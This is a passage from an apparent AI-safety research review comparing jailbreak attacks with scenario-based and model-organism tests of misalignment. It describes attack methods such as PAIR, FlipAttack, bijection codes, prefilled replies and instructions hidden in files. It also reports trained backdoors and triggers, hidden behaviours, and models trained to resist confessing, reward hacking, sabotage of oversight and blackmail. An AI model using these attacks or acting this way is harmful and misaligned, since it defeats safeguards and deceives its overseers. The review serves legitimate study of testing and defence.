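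Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) studied only jailbreaks in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. They converted responses from 82 models into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then predicted how vulnerable a model was from the five models whose responses were most similar to its own. This mostly worked better than using the average for models from the same developer, which suggests that similarity between models depends on more than who made them.

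Prompts without harmful content predicted vulnerability about as well as prompts from a typical harmful category. Helm and colleagues conclude that the method detects a model's general behaviour, not its weakness on particular topics. This gives some support to the idea of a common disposition, but the harmless prompts came from a collection of attack conversations and may share some of their style. The study also didn't test whether similar models commit similar unprompted harms.

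In its most impressive result, the method used about 50 prompts instead of 2,622 and identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with a score of 0.94, where guessing would score about 0.25 and perfect identification 1. But at that number of prompts, it gave 84% of the weight to a simple count of successful attacks, so the result depends less on general behaviour than it first appears. Similarity between responses still scored 0.87 without that count.

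Helm and colleagues also tested one small model, Gemma 3 4B, with 100 different sets of standing instructions. The attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80% depending on the instructions. A model's place in a jailbreak ranking may therefore depend heavily on the instructions it had during the test, which limits what these comparisons can establish about the model itself.

### Attacks written in prose

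Petrova and Burden include jailbreak attempts, prefill attacks and social engineering in their robustness scenarios, but they don't describe any attacks that use strings found by optimisation. People reviewed the machine-written scenarios for realism and would probably have rejected odd-looking strings. Wang and colleagues' jailbreak templates are also ordinary prose. Both studies therefore mostly test attacks that depend on what the text means, as the scenarios do.

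This could make robustness look more closely connected to other behaviours than it would under an automated search, and the loadings are consistent with that. Resistance to gradually escalating requests, in effect a conversational jailbreak, had a loading of 0.904, and its correlation of 0.936 with refusing to deceive was the highest between any two behaviours. Resistance to prefill attacks, which depend less on persuasion, had a loading of only 0.493. A shortage of scenarios is unlikely to explain the difference, because the three robustness behaviours averaged 25 scenarios each, about the same as the other behaviours.

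Ren and colleagues included both MACHIAVELLI and attacks with optimised strings, made using the method of Zou and colleagues, but they compared each test with capability rather than with the other. None of these studies directly compares the two kinds of test, which would require scores for the same models on unprompted harmful action and on attacks with optimised strings, preferably with several models from each developer.

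## Experiments on models trained to fail in known ways

When an ordinary model passes a test, researchers can't tell whether it has no fault or the test missed one. So they train a model to misbehave in a particular way and give it several tests. Because they know the fault is there, they can see which tests detect it and which miss it. They call such models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

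This approach also avoids a problem with comparing ordinary models, whose safety scores may rise together because some developers work harder on everything. Two model organisms can start as identical copies and differ only in a few thousand training examples. If one then fails a test that the other reliably passes, those examples are almost certainly the reason.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the assistant didn't warn them about it. The resulting model misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

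*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control groups that help to explain why training on insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned. The researchers trained one group on secure answers to the same tasks. They trained the other on the same insecure code, but had the users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither group became broadly misaligned on the standard questions. Since the second group had learned to write the same code as the misaligned models, the difference must have come from whether the user had asked for insecure code. The same distinction separates harmful compliance from unprompted harmful action, though these requests were much more innocent than the ones in a jailbreak test.

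The standard test has eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" None asks for anything harmful, so a harmful answer is unprompted. This makes the test more like a scenario-based test than a jailbreak, although the model can only reply in text. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues chose these eight questions after seeing the answers, because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

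Schreiber and Goldstein wrote a larger test of 240 unfinished sentences and compared each model fine-tuned on insecure code with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. In one sentence, someone had betrayed the speaker's trust. The DeepSeek-V3.1 copy trained on secure code completed it with the speaker ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

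The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both of their training runs. Training on reckless medical advice had a much stronger effect and produced misalignment in all 12. However, the test includes questions about harm and people's safety, so some of those failures may just be what the training taught.

### Separating misalignment from weak refusal

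A more direct experiment would make some models broadly misaligned and train others to accept harmful requests, then give both groups the same open questions and harmful requests. If the two kinds of test find different faults, each group should mainly fail one kind of test. Betley and colleagues included a comparison like this, using "jailbroken" models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, also treat emergent misalignment as related to, but distinct from, weakened refusal. But Betley and colleagues' "jailbroken" models were fine-tuned rather than attacked, so even if each group failed only one kind of test, the result wouldn't show what an attack string does.

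*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) tested an OpenAI model that allows a similar comparison, a version of GPT-4o whose training left out refusals and rewarded it for answering every query. On 44 open questions, it scored 7% for misalignment. The failures were in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and the model did not seem misaligned in general. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice made it about as misaligned as it made models with the usual safety training. A model can therefore lose its refusals, or never have them, without becoming broadly misaligned. Having refusals also gave the other models little protection against this kind of fine-tuning.

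The separation isn't complete, though. The model recommended suicide without being asked to, and the researchers think this behaviour probably came from the training that taught it to answer everything. Refusal training also made a difference in another model, o3-mini. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward it for bad answers, the versions without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the versions with it.

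Another way to look for a connection is to retrain misaligned models and see whether both problems change together. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, did this with 108 model organisms and seven methods that train a model to agree with itself. Changes in misalignment were weakly correlated with changes in scores on StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests. The correlation was about 0.23 in absolute value, so one would account for about 5% of the variation in the other (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Its sign is hard to interpret because the paper's text and a caption are inconsistent about which direction is safer.

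The same training also affected different faults in opposite ways. Two of the methods reduced emergent misalignment in about three quarters of runs, but every method usually worsened sycophancy (here, confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem). If these faults came from one general disposition, a treatment that reduced one should usually have reduced the others.

Schreiber and Goldstein's results can be used to calculate how much two tests overlap. In their coding experiments, the test of unfinished sentences found a problem in seven training runs, and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, found one in 13. Five runs failed both, so union coverage was 15 runs and the Jaccard overlap was 5/15, or 0.33. TruthfulQA found eight runs that the first test missed, and the first test found two that TruthfulQA missed. The seven runs were 28% of the total, so there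 were about 25 runs. Two unrelated tests with these failure counts would share an average of 3.6 failures and would share five or more over 20% of the time, so this overlap is compatible with chance. Neither test is a jailbreak, but the example shows that someone who relies on one measure of a damaged model could easily miss another kind of damage.

Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours separately, using 3,202 test items on eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. They found that models with similar overall rates on the eight standard questions could have very different profiles across the behaviours. For four of the behaviours, including dangerous content and help with weapons of mass destruction, a refusal counts as good behaviour. The others, such as deception, require an answer that the judge can compare with the truth.

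Domingues and colleagues include refusals when calculating the rate for dangerous content but leave them out for deception. If a model gives 100 coherent responses, of which 60 are refusals and ten are harmful, the rate is 10/100, or 10%, by the first method and 10/40, or 25%, by the second. A model that started refusing more often would improve on the first measure even if the answers it did give were just as bad as before.

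They also checked whether their more pointed questions might work as jailbreaks, producing failures that the fine-tuning hadn't caused. They fine-tuned copies on the same training prompts but with harmless answers. These copies showed almost no increase in misbehaviour on the same test questions, so the questions alone were not responsible.

### Failures that need a cue

A model may also pass a test despite having the fault, because the test lacks whatever triggers it. Dubiński and colleagues studied three ways of reducing emergent misalignment: mixing the bad training examples with harmless ones, training the model on harmless examples afterwards, and adding text during training that made the bad behaviour seem acceptable. All three can make a model look safe on the standard questions, but the misalignment came back when the researchers changed the questions to resemble the bad training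 examples.

| Training | Without a cue | Cue | With the cue |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with poisonous ingredients | 0% | A question about boredom mentions a fishing trip instead of a road trip | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | Instructions to answer as a Python string | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users requested for teaching | Near 0% | A note that the answer is for a class | 7.1% |
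| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0% | Instructions to answer as a Python string | 0.41% |

The third row shows that the models trained on requested code had seemed unharmed in the earlier result because nobody had asked them the questions in a classroom setting. The effect was much smaller in GPT-4o, at 0.3%, so it depends on the model as well as the training.

The cue doesn't have to mean anything bad. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with instructions to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. They hoped the model would learn to show the behaviour only when given those instructions. When they left the instructions out, most versions of the model rarely or never said they were Hitler. With the instructions, they did so nearly every time, compared with 31% for models trained without them.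 Instructions never to adopt an unexpected character also led the models to say they were Hitler at substantial rates. All these tests kept a distinctive answer format from the training data, so the format was part of the trigger too.

Fixed scenarios can easily miss a fault like this. If a model misbehaves in 25% of conversations that contain a cue, and the cue appears in one conversation out of 1,000, the overall failure rate is 0.025%. A tester who drew 1,000 ordinary conversations at random would have only about a 22% chance of seeing any failures. Repeating a single scenario that lacked the cue would never reveal the fault.

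Jailbreak searches that randomly capitalize and scramble letters will almost never turn a prompt about a road trip into one about a fishing trip. The usual string search is designed to find text that makes a model agree to a harmful request, so it is poorly suited to finding harmful answers to harmless questions. Someone could instead search for text that produces a particular harmful answer, but this can work on ordinary models too, so success would mean little unless the search did much worse on a clean copy of the model.

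An automated auditor writes ordinary sentences, so it could mention a fishing trip, but only by guessing. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that anyone unfamiliar with the training data would guess the right cues, or that trying every possible cue would be practical. They suggest broadening the standard tests or using a tool that looks for likely triggers in the structure of the training data.

Sometimes a model's misbehavior depends on whether it has a task to carry out. Dubiński and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that had learned reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. After safety training in chat, the models no longer misbehaved in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some tests where they acted as agents. This is fairly direct evidence that scenarios with tools can reveal faults that chat questions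 miss.

In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues had already deliberately trained models to act maliciously when they saw a hidden trigger. The behaviour could survive further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs meant to make it fail. Conditional misalignment produces similar behaviour, but training creates the trigger by accident, so nobody has a record of what it is.

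### Audits of hidden behaviours

The tests so far mostly look for behaviours the researchers already had in mind, but an auditor of a new model also has to work out what is wrong. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models for practising this. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They made four versions for each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to admit to it.

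An investigator model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each of them with different sets of tools. After each investigation, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set. The investigator could always chat with the model, so the other rows in this table show the results when it also had additional tools.

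| Added tool | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---:|
| None, chat only | 35.5% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings for the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Altering internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

Petri, the automated auditor described earlier, helped the investigator find some behaviours but not others. In 41 of 64 investigations with Petri's transcripts, the investigator found a tendency to defer to users who were wrong, compared with 17 using chat alone. For a tendency to withhold information from people who might harm animals, the figures were 37 with the transcripts and 60 with chat alone. Petri used its standard seeds, many of which involve opportunities for high-stakes sabotage and have little to do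 with animals.

The investigator could still have found the animal behaviour by chatting with the model. But when it read Petri's summaries, it asked only about a third as many questions of its own, and half of these investigations used those questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Adding a second test can therefore reduce what an investigator finds if it takes attention away from the first. Union coverage would not reflect this reduction, because it is calculated as if both tests run in full.

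The closest thing to a jailbreak in AuditBench was writing the start of the tested model's reply, as it didn't include optimised strings or fuzzing. This worked no better than chat when the investigator wrote the openings itself, because it often chose words the tested model would probably have said anyway. When another model supplied many different openings, the success rate rose to 51.6%. On one group of models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in one of 16 investigations using chat alone, and in 15 with the help of these openings. A technique that attackers use to get forbidden answers can therefore also help uncover a tendency unrelated to harmful requests.

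How well the tools worked depended on how the models had learned their behaviour. Models that had learned it from documents describing a fictional model were the easiest to expose. Asking them to continue a text succeeded in more than 80% of investigations, perhaps because this resembled their training. For models that had learned from example conversations and had also received the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

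Sheshadri and colleagues used hostile prompts and prefilled replies to make the models admit what they did, then trained them to resist these attacks. Afterwards, the models confessed much less often but still showed the behaviour more than the original Llama did. The training made them better at withstanding one kind of attack but did not remove the fault. Resisting questions about a secret isn't the same as resisting requests for dangerous instructions, but the result is a reason not to treat resistance to attack as a sign of good conduct.

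In a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams of human auditors discovered a model's hidden reward-hacking objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. In another study, auditors who could prompt the models but not inspect their internals failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

### Refusal and personas inside the model

Studying a model's internal activity can help show whether misalignment and weak refusal have the same cause. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity down into many separate signals called features. They compared the features in GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, then strengthened or weakened the ones that had changed most.

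The researchers called one especially important feature the "toxic persona" feature because it was most active on text quoting morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It was also strongly active on jailbreak prompts that ask a model to adopt a persona. "DAN", a persona from a well-known jailbreak, appeared in the written reasoning of some misaligned reasoning models. These results suggest that persona jailbreaks, a common type, share part of their cause with emergent misalignment.

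*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found a similar pattern in several other models. Fine-tuning that caused misalignment strengthened features related to jailbreaks, roleplay and manipulation, and weakened features related to refusal. The overlap may not extend to attacks that use strings of odd symbols, since these contain no instruction to play a character. Neither study tested whether such strings activate the toxic persona.

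There is also more than one misaligned persona. Strengthening the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't increase its factual errors, while a feature related to satire did cause factual errors. Models fine-tuned on different bad advice also had different combinations of active features. This may partly explain why Domingues and colleagues found such different profiles despite similar overall rates.

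Refusing harmful requests seems to be separate from detecting them. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fine-tuned three small coding models on 300 harmful requests and answers, after which the models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests in a test. But a simple classifier reading the models' internal activity could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. Its AUC, the chance that it would rate a random harmful request above a random harmless one, stayed above 0.97. The researchers trained a new classifier for each model, so the result doesn't show that the original safety mechanism survived intact.

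A model's persona can still affect whether it refuses. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to a compliant persona and to refusal. The two were nearly perpendicular, so the persona is not simply the opposite of refusal. But strengthening the persona suppressed refusal, and removing it late in the model's processing restored refusal. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes that it should refuse, but the persona prevents the refusal. They studied only two small models, and many of the responses that weren't refusals were incoherent rather than harmful.

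Researchers also disagree about where emergent misalignment comes from. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that fine-tuning mainly erodes earlier alignment training. In its main example, the misaligned model and the original model before alignment training both gave a harmful answer a much higher probability than the aligned model did. If erosion is the explanation, it could easily weaken refusal as well. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models that started out better aligned tended to worsen more (a correlation of −0.60), although they warn that such models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

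By contrast, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) claims that fine-tuning draws on a persona already in the model. Its researchers identified the persona before training any misaligned models, so it can't be only a product of that training. Both accounts may be right. A model could learn unpleasant characters from its pretraining data, learn not to play them during alignment training, and start again when later training rewards it. The GPT-4o that never learned to refuse is evidence against a simple version of the erosion account, because it lacked refusals but didn't show the broader problem. Other training may still have suppressed its personas, though.

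Internal evidence can also reveal a fault that neither kind of test has found. When only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was noticeably more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. The score did not rise until the share of bad examples reached a threshold between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject. However, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues knew what misbehaviour to look for and had the original model for comparison. Finding an unknown fault would be much harder.

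### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Critics may object that nobody trains a commercial model on thousands of examples of insecure code and then releases it. Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment results largely from training for too long. On average, their models had learned 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared, so stopping earlier would usually have avoided it. If they are right, the effect may be better evidence about careless fine-tuning than about how a leading model would fail.

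Faults from more natural training may be narrower than planted ones in some cases and resemble them in others. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding problems. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. MacDiarmid and colleagues found broader misalignment after reward hacking in a realistic training process.

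Planted faults may also be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, while a fault that developed gradually might be spread more widely. They used one main base model, which had its own quirks, and an auditor could correctly report one of these and get no credit. In other ways their models may be harder to audit than ordinary ones, since most ordinary models haven't been trained to hide a particular habit.

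These objections weaken some conclusions more than others. If a tool can't find an obvious fault that researchers planted, people probably shouldn't rely on it to rule out subtler ones. Finding the planted fault is weaker evidence that the tool works, because it may be detecting traces of the fine-tuning. A single model that lacks refusals but isn't broadly misaligned, however artificial its training, is enough to show that the first failure can occur without the second, but not how often this happens in the models people use.

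## Which requests fail under which attack, and attacks placed inside scenarios

Jailbreak researchers have begun to measure which failures one attack finds and another misses by trying different attacks on the same requests. Experiments on deliberately damaged models don't show which failures a second test would add in an ordinary model. Some researchers have also varied the context in which an attack appears.

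### Different attacks on the same requests

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested 100 HarmBench requests with PAIR, an attack in which one model writes a jailbreak prompt, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt. PAIR has three templates, which tell the attacking model to use role play, logical argument or appeals to authority. The table shows the results after three rounds, and its last row gives the combined success rate that three unrelated attacks with the same individual rates would reach.

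| Requests broken | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Role play | 53% | 61% |
| Logical argument | 55% | 64% |
| Appeal to authority | 69% | 75% |
| At least one template | 88% | 93% |
| Expected from unrelated attacks | 93% | 96% |

A developer who tested Mistral-7B with only the best template would have missed 19 of the 88 vulnerable requests. But many requests were vulnerable to more than one template. The three templates had 177 successes in total, an average of two per vulnerable request.

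Together, the templates succeed on slightly fewer requests than unrelated attacks would. They would succeed on more than unrelated attacks if each specialised in requests that the others couldn't break. Some requests may be easy for every template, which would increase the overlap and could hide a little specialisation.

The study also lacks a control in which the best template gets three separate runs. If every request had the same 69% chance of failing on each run, three runs would break 97% of them. The real figure would be lower because some requests are harder than others, but extra attempts alone could explain some or all of the gain from 69% to 88%.

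Bijection learning, the other attack that Maple and colleagues tested, comes close to providing this control. It teaches the target a letter-substitution code through examples, then sends the harmful request in that code. The researchers tried 36 settings, varying the number of examples and the number of letters left unchanged. In six of them, the code left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request was effectively in plain text. These six differed only in the number of examples, yet they produced the best single result on every model.

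| Requests broken | Best setting | Any of the six plain-text settings | Any of the 36 settings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 83% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 31% | 43% |

On Qwen3-0.6B, 31 of the 33 percentage points gained by using more settings came from changing the number of examples in a plain-text prompt, so most of the extra coverage doesn't seem to come from different attack methods. Llama-3.1-8B is a partial exception, since the settings that used a real code added 12 points to the 31% that the plain-text settings reached.

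*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) already counted a request as broken if any attack worked on it. The paper called this an "adaptive attack" because it imitates someone who can choose the right method for each request. On 32 requests from developers' own safety tests, the best single attack of the 28 tested worked 94% of the time on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude v1.3. At least one attack worked on every request for both models.

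They also tried their strongest attacks on 317 new requests. Two of the attacks succeeded against Claude v1.3 on 87% and 89% of requests, and at least one of the two succeeded on 99%. That is about what we would expect if their failures were unrelated, even though the two attacks shared most of their ingredients. Both told the model how to begin its answer, banned common refusal words and encoded the request. If such similar attacks miss different requests, the misses probably depend on small details of wording.

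A role-play prompt that succeeded on 75% of the 32 requests with GPT-4 never worked on Claude v1.3, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. The overlap between the requests that two attacks succeed on may therefore depend on which attacks the model's developer has already trained it to resist.

None of this measures the overlap between jailbreaks and scenario-based tests, because every item on these lists is a request for harm.

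### Safe requests and susceptible requests

To predict which requests two tests will both break, it would help to know why some requests are harder than others. Biroli models this for Best-of-N, the fuzzing attack that keeps altering a request at random. Each request has a base level of safety, α, and a separate susceptibility to alteration, β. At the usual sampling temperature of 1, the chance that an altered request gets a harmful answer is

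p = e^−(α + η),

where η is the extra resistance that this particular alteration meets. It varies randomly from one alteration to the next, with an average of 1/β. Averaging over all alterations gives a success rate of

e^−α × β / (1 + β).

For a typical request to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, α is about 1.81 and β about 0.41. Even the most effective alteration would then succeed only 16% of the time, and the average one about 5%. Two requests could have the same average success rate even if the model is only moderately safe on one and very safe on the other, because alterations work unusually well on the second.

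The correlation between base safety and susceptibility therefore affects how much the two tests' failures overlap. If it is negative, requests with low base safety also tend to be more susceptible to alteration, so a test that exploits low base safety and one that exploits susceptibility should often find the same failures. If it is positive, requests with high base safety tend to be more susceptible, and the failures should overlap less.

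For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the correlation was +0.48 when a judge called Granite Guardian scored the answers and −0.24 when HarmBench's classifier did. Both scored the same set of about twelve million answers, so the choice of judge alone could reverse the conclusion.

The negative figure has somewhat better support. Biroli checked 500 answers from a related run by hand and estimated that only 14% of those Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those HarmBench flagged. On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 answers flagged by Granite alone were harmful. The four other models in the study also had negative correlations under the Granite judge, though Gemma's is compatible with zero. A larger Qwen model had a correlation of −0.22 under either judge.

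However, HarmBench's classifier missed most of the harmful answers that at least one judge caught. Of the 96 answers that both judges had passed and Biroli could classify, three were also harmful. If that rate held for all 3.8 million such answers, the judges would have missed roughly 120,000 harmful answers, about four times as many as they caught. The sample is small, but this many possible misses leave the sign of the correlation uncertain.

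Judge errors can also inflate union coverage. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers at random, testing a request in 36 settings would produce at least one false failure about 30% of the time. Maple and colleagues also used HarmBench's classifier. On Llama-3.1-8B, it flagged none of the 2,400 answers from the 24 settings that changed the most letters. This is some evidence that false flags are rare, although answers to heavily coded requests may be unusually easy to judge.

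### The failures that remain after a defence

Researchers can also test whether attacks share a cause by removing that cause and seeing which attacks still work. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) studied six attacks, including optimised strings, PAIR and FlipAttack, which reverses the order of the words in a request and tells the model to restore it. All six weakened the same internal refusal signal, by up to 83%. When the researchers removed this signal from Llama 3 8B, the model answered 92% of harmful requests without any attack.

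They then trained models to refuse without depending on any one signal. At each step, they found a signal that the model needed in order to refuse, blocked it along with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse anyway. After ten steps, removing all ten signals from Llama 3 8B raised its rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. Across five models, the average success rate of the six attacks fell from about 28% to 1.6%.

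Results for four of the defended models show that the remaining failures vary greatly by attack. In the last column, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply.

| Defended model | Average of six attacks | Most successful of the six | Prefilled reply |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% | PAIR, 1.5% | 83.5% to 87.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.1% | Optimised string, 3.0% | 5.5% or less |
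| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1% | FlipAttack, 3.0% | 5.5% or less |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.6% | FlipAttack, 21.5% | 5.5% or less |

Llama 3 8B is the safest of these models by the six-attack average, but it is by far the easiest to jailbreak with a prefilled reply. Gemma 2 9B has the highest average, almost entirely because of FlipAttack. Repeated attempts also expose failures that the average doesn't show. The defended Gemma 2 2B still gave a harmful answer to 12% of requests after 7,200 Best-of-N attempts, down from 82% before the defence.

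So attacks that weaken the same signal in an undefended model can have very different success rates once its developer has dealt with that signal. A developer who retested the defended model with only one of these attacks might badly misjudge how vulnerable it still was. Coalson and Hong report each attack's success rate but not which requests it succeeded on, so their results can't show whether the remaining attacks succeed on the same requests. They also didn't test whether the defence affects what a model does unasked, such as blackmail. It might make no difference there, because the harmful half of the training data paired harmful requests with refusals.

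### Whether context and attack add up

If a request's context and the attack used with it affect the model independently, a tester could measure each effect alone and add the results. If they interact, some failures will appear only when a particular context is combined with a particular attack, and testers will miss them if they run scenarios and jailbreak searches only separately.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, gave seven open models standing instructions to adopt one of five personality traits, such as openness or conscientiousness, then tried three jailbreak attacks. They had prepared the attacks on models without these instructions and reused them unchanged. The instructions had the largest effect on Llama-2-7B, under an attack that searches for effective prompts using the probabilities the model assigns to its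 next words.

| Llama-2-7B | Plain harmful requests | Requests with the attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| No personality instructions | 0% | 2% |
| Told to be conscientious | 0% | 58% |

If the effects added up, the attack would also succeed 2% of the time on the conscientious model. The other 56 percentage points appear only when the personality and the attack are combined. A tester who tried them only separately would have concluded that the model was almost completely safe.

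But the personality and the attack can interact in their success rates even if their effects inside the model simply add up. Suppose a model answers a harmful request only if it is pushed past a threshold of 10, and the personality and the attack each push it by 6. Neither works alone, but together they push it by 12 and the model answers.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In Llama-2-13B, Park and colleagues found an internal direction that separated successful from failed jailbreaks. Across six conditions, the model's average position along this direction correlated at 0.94 with the attack success rate, as if each personality had moved the model closer to the threshold or further from it. With a set of role prompts written by ordinary users, the correlation was 0.61. The researchers don't claim that movement along this direction causes the failures.

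The differences between attacks are harder to explain as simple addition. On Llama-2-7B, the conscientious personality raised the success rate by 56 points under one attack, but by only 4 under PAIR and 0 under the third. This isn't conclusive, because an attack that started far below the threshold might still fall short with the personality added. The effects also varied by model, as conscientiousness made no difference to Llama-2-13B under the first attack and reduced the success rate on Llama 3 8B by 12 points. The result of a new combination therefore can't be safely predicted from its separate parts.

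The effect of assigning a personality also depends on how the instructions are worded. The original instructions to be agreeable lowered the attack's success rate on Llama-2-13B from 14% to 6%, but ten paraphrases of them raised it to 18.4% on average. Ordinary roles can also have large effects. Under the same attack, telling this model to act as a philosophy tutor raised the rate by 50 percentage points, while telling it to act as a performance engineer lowered it by 10.

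In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, Park and colleagues found at least one personality that increased the success rate. With five personalities and few requests in the test set, one of them could easily do slightly better by chance in any given combination. But the increase from 2% to 58% is much too large to explain by chance.

These contexts are only a few lines of instructions, with no mailbox, tools or threat of replacement, so the study can't show how an attack would affect a model in a full scenario. It also reports success rates without listing the requests, so it doesn't show whether attacks succeeded on the same requests under different personalities.

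### Attacks on agents

Other studies put harmful requests into tasks for agents. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes work by Kumar and colleagues in which GPT-4o's rate of harmful compliance was 12% in chat, 74% when it controlled a web browser, and 100% when the researchers also used several attacks on the browser agent. The browser setting therefore exposed most of the failures without any attack. The survey doesn't give a rate for the same attacks in chat, so we can't tell from it whether context and attack interact. Even with that rate, an interaction would be hard to detect because the combined rate can't exceed 100%.

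*Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) found a smaller effect when it rewrote 176 harmful AgentHarm requests to fit scenarios that had worked as jailbreaks in text. A Qwen model completed 32.7% of the harmful work on average, up from 25.6%, while its refusal rate fell from 89.2% to 81.2%. The two rates can add up to more than 100% because an agent may carry out part of a task before refusing the rest.

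An agent may fail at a harmful task even when a jailbreak gets past its refusal. In *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a study of agents that act in a physical environment, jailbreaks made models more willing to plan hazardous actions, but few plans succeeded. An agent based on a GPT model still rejected 84.9% of instructions to harm people and completed the harmful action only 0.59% of the time. Agents' limited capabilities may therefore explain some of the difference between attacks in chat and attacks on agents.

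An attack's success can also depend on how it enters the task. *LITMUS* (2026) compared openly adversarial prompts with harmful instructions hidden in files, web pages or add-on skills that an agent reads as part of its work. The hidden instructions were the most successful against both DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claiming that the agent was in a debugging mode or a security test made DeepSeek moderately more compliant but didn't have this effect on Claude. A jailbreak prompt's failure in chat may therefore be weak evidence of whether the same request would work if hidden in a file.

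### The missing comparison

These studies place attacks inside scenarios, but in all of them someone asks for the harm, even if the request arrives through a web page. The scenarios therefore test whether a model complies with harmful requests. No published study appears to have tested the same behaviours in the same models using both optimised attacks and scenarios in which no one asks for the harm, then reported which failures the two methods had in common.

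A modest version would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take strings known to weaken a model's refusals and add them to the files in a blackmail scenario, without asking for blackmail. They would also need runs with random strings of the same length, because strange text might confuse the model or make it suspect a test. If the attack strings increased blackmail much more than the random ones did, they would probably be weakening something broader than refusal. If they made no difference, but still got that model to comply with harmful requests, that would suggest jailbreaks and scenarios expose different weaknesses, and the evidence would be much more direct than any correlation.

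## Developers' assessments and real incidents

Companies that release large models usually run both scenario-based alignment tests and jailbreak attacks on the same model, but they rarely report which failures came up in both. Their results do show whether a model that does badly on one kind of test also does badly on the other. Real incidents show what goes wrong in situations that nobody designed as a test.

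### The 2025 exchange

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half, which tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. OpenAI (2025) published its half on the same day, with results for the same six models.

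Anthropic relied mainly on an auditing agent of the kind described earlier and gave it 250 seed prompts to start from. Each score is an average over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. A Claude model scored the conversations, normally without being told which model it was judging.

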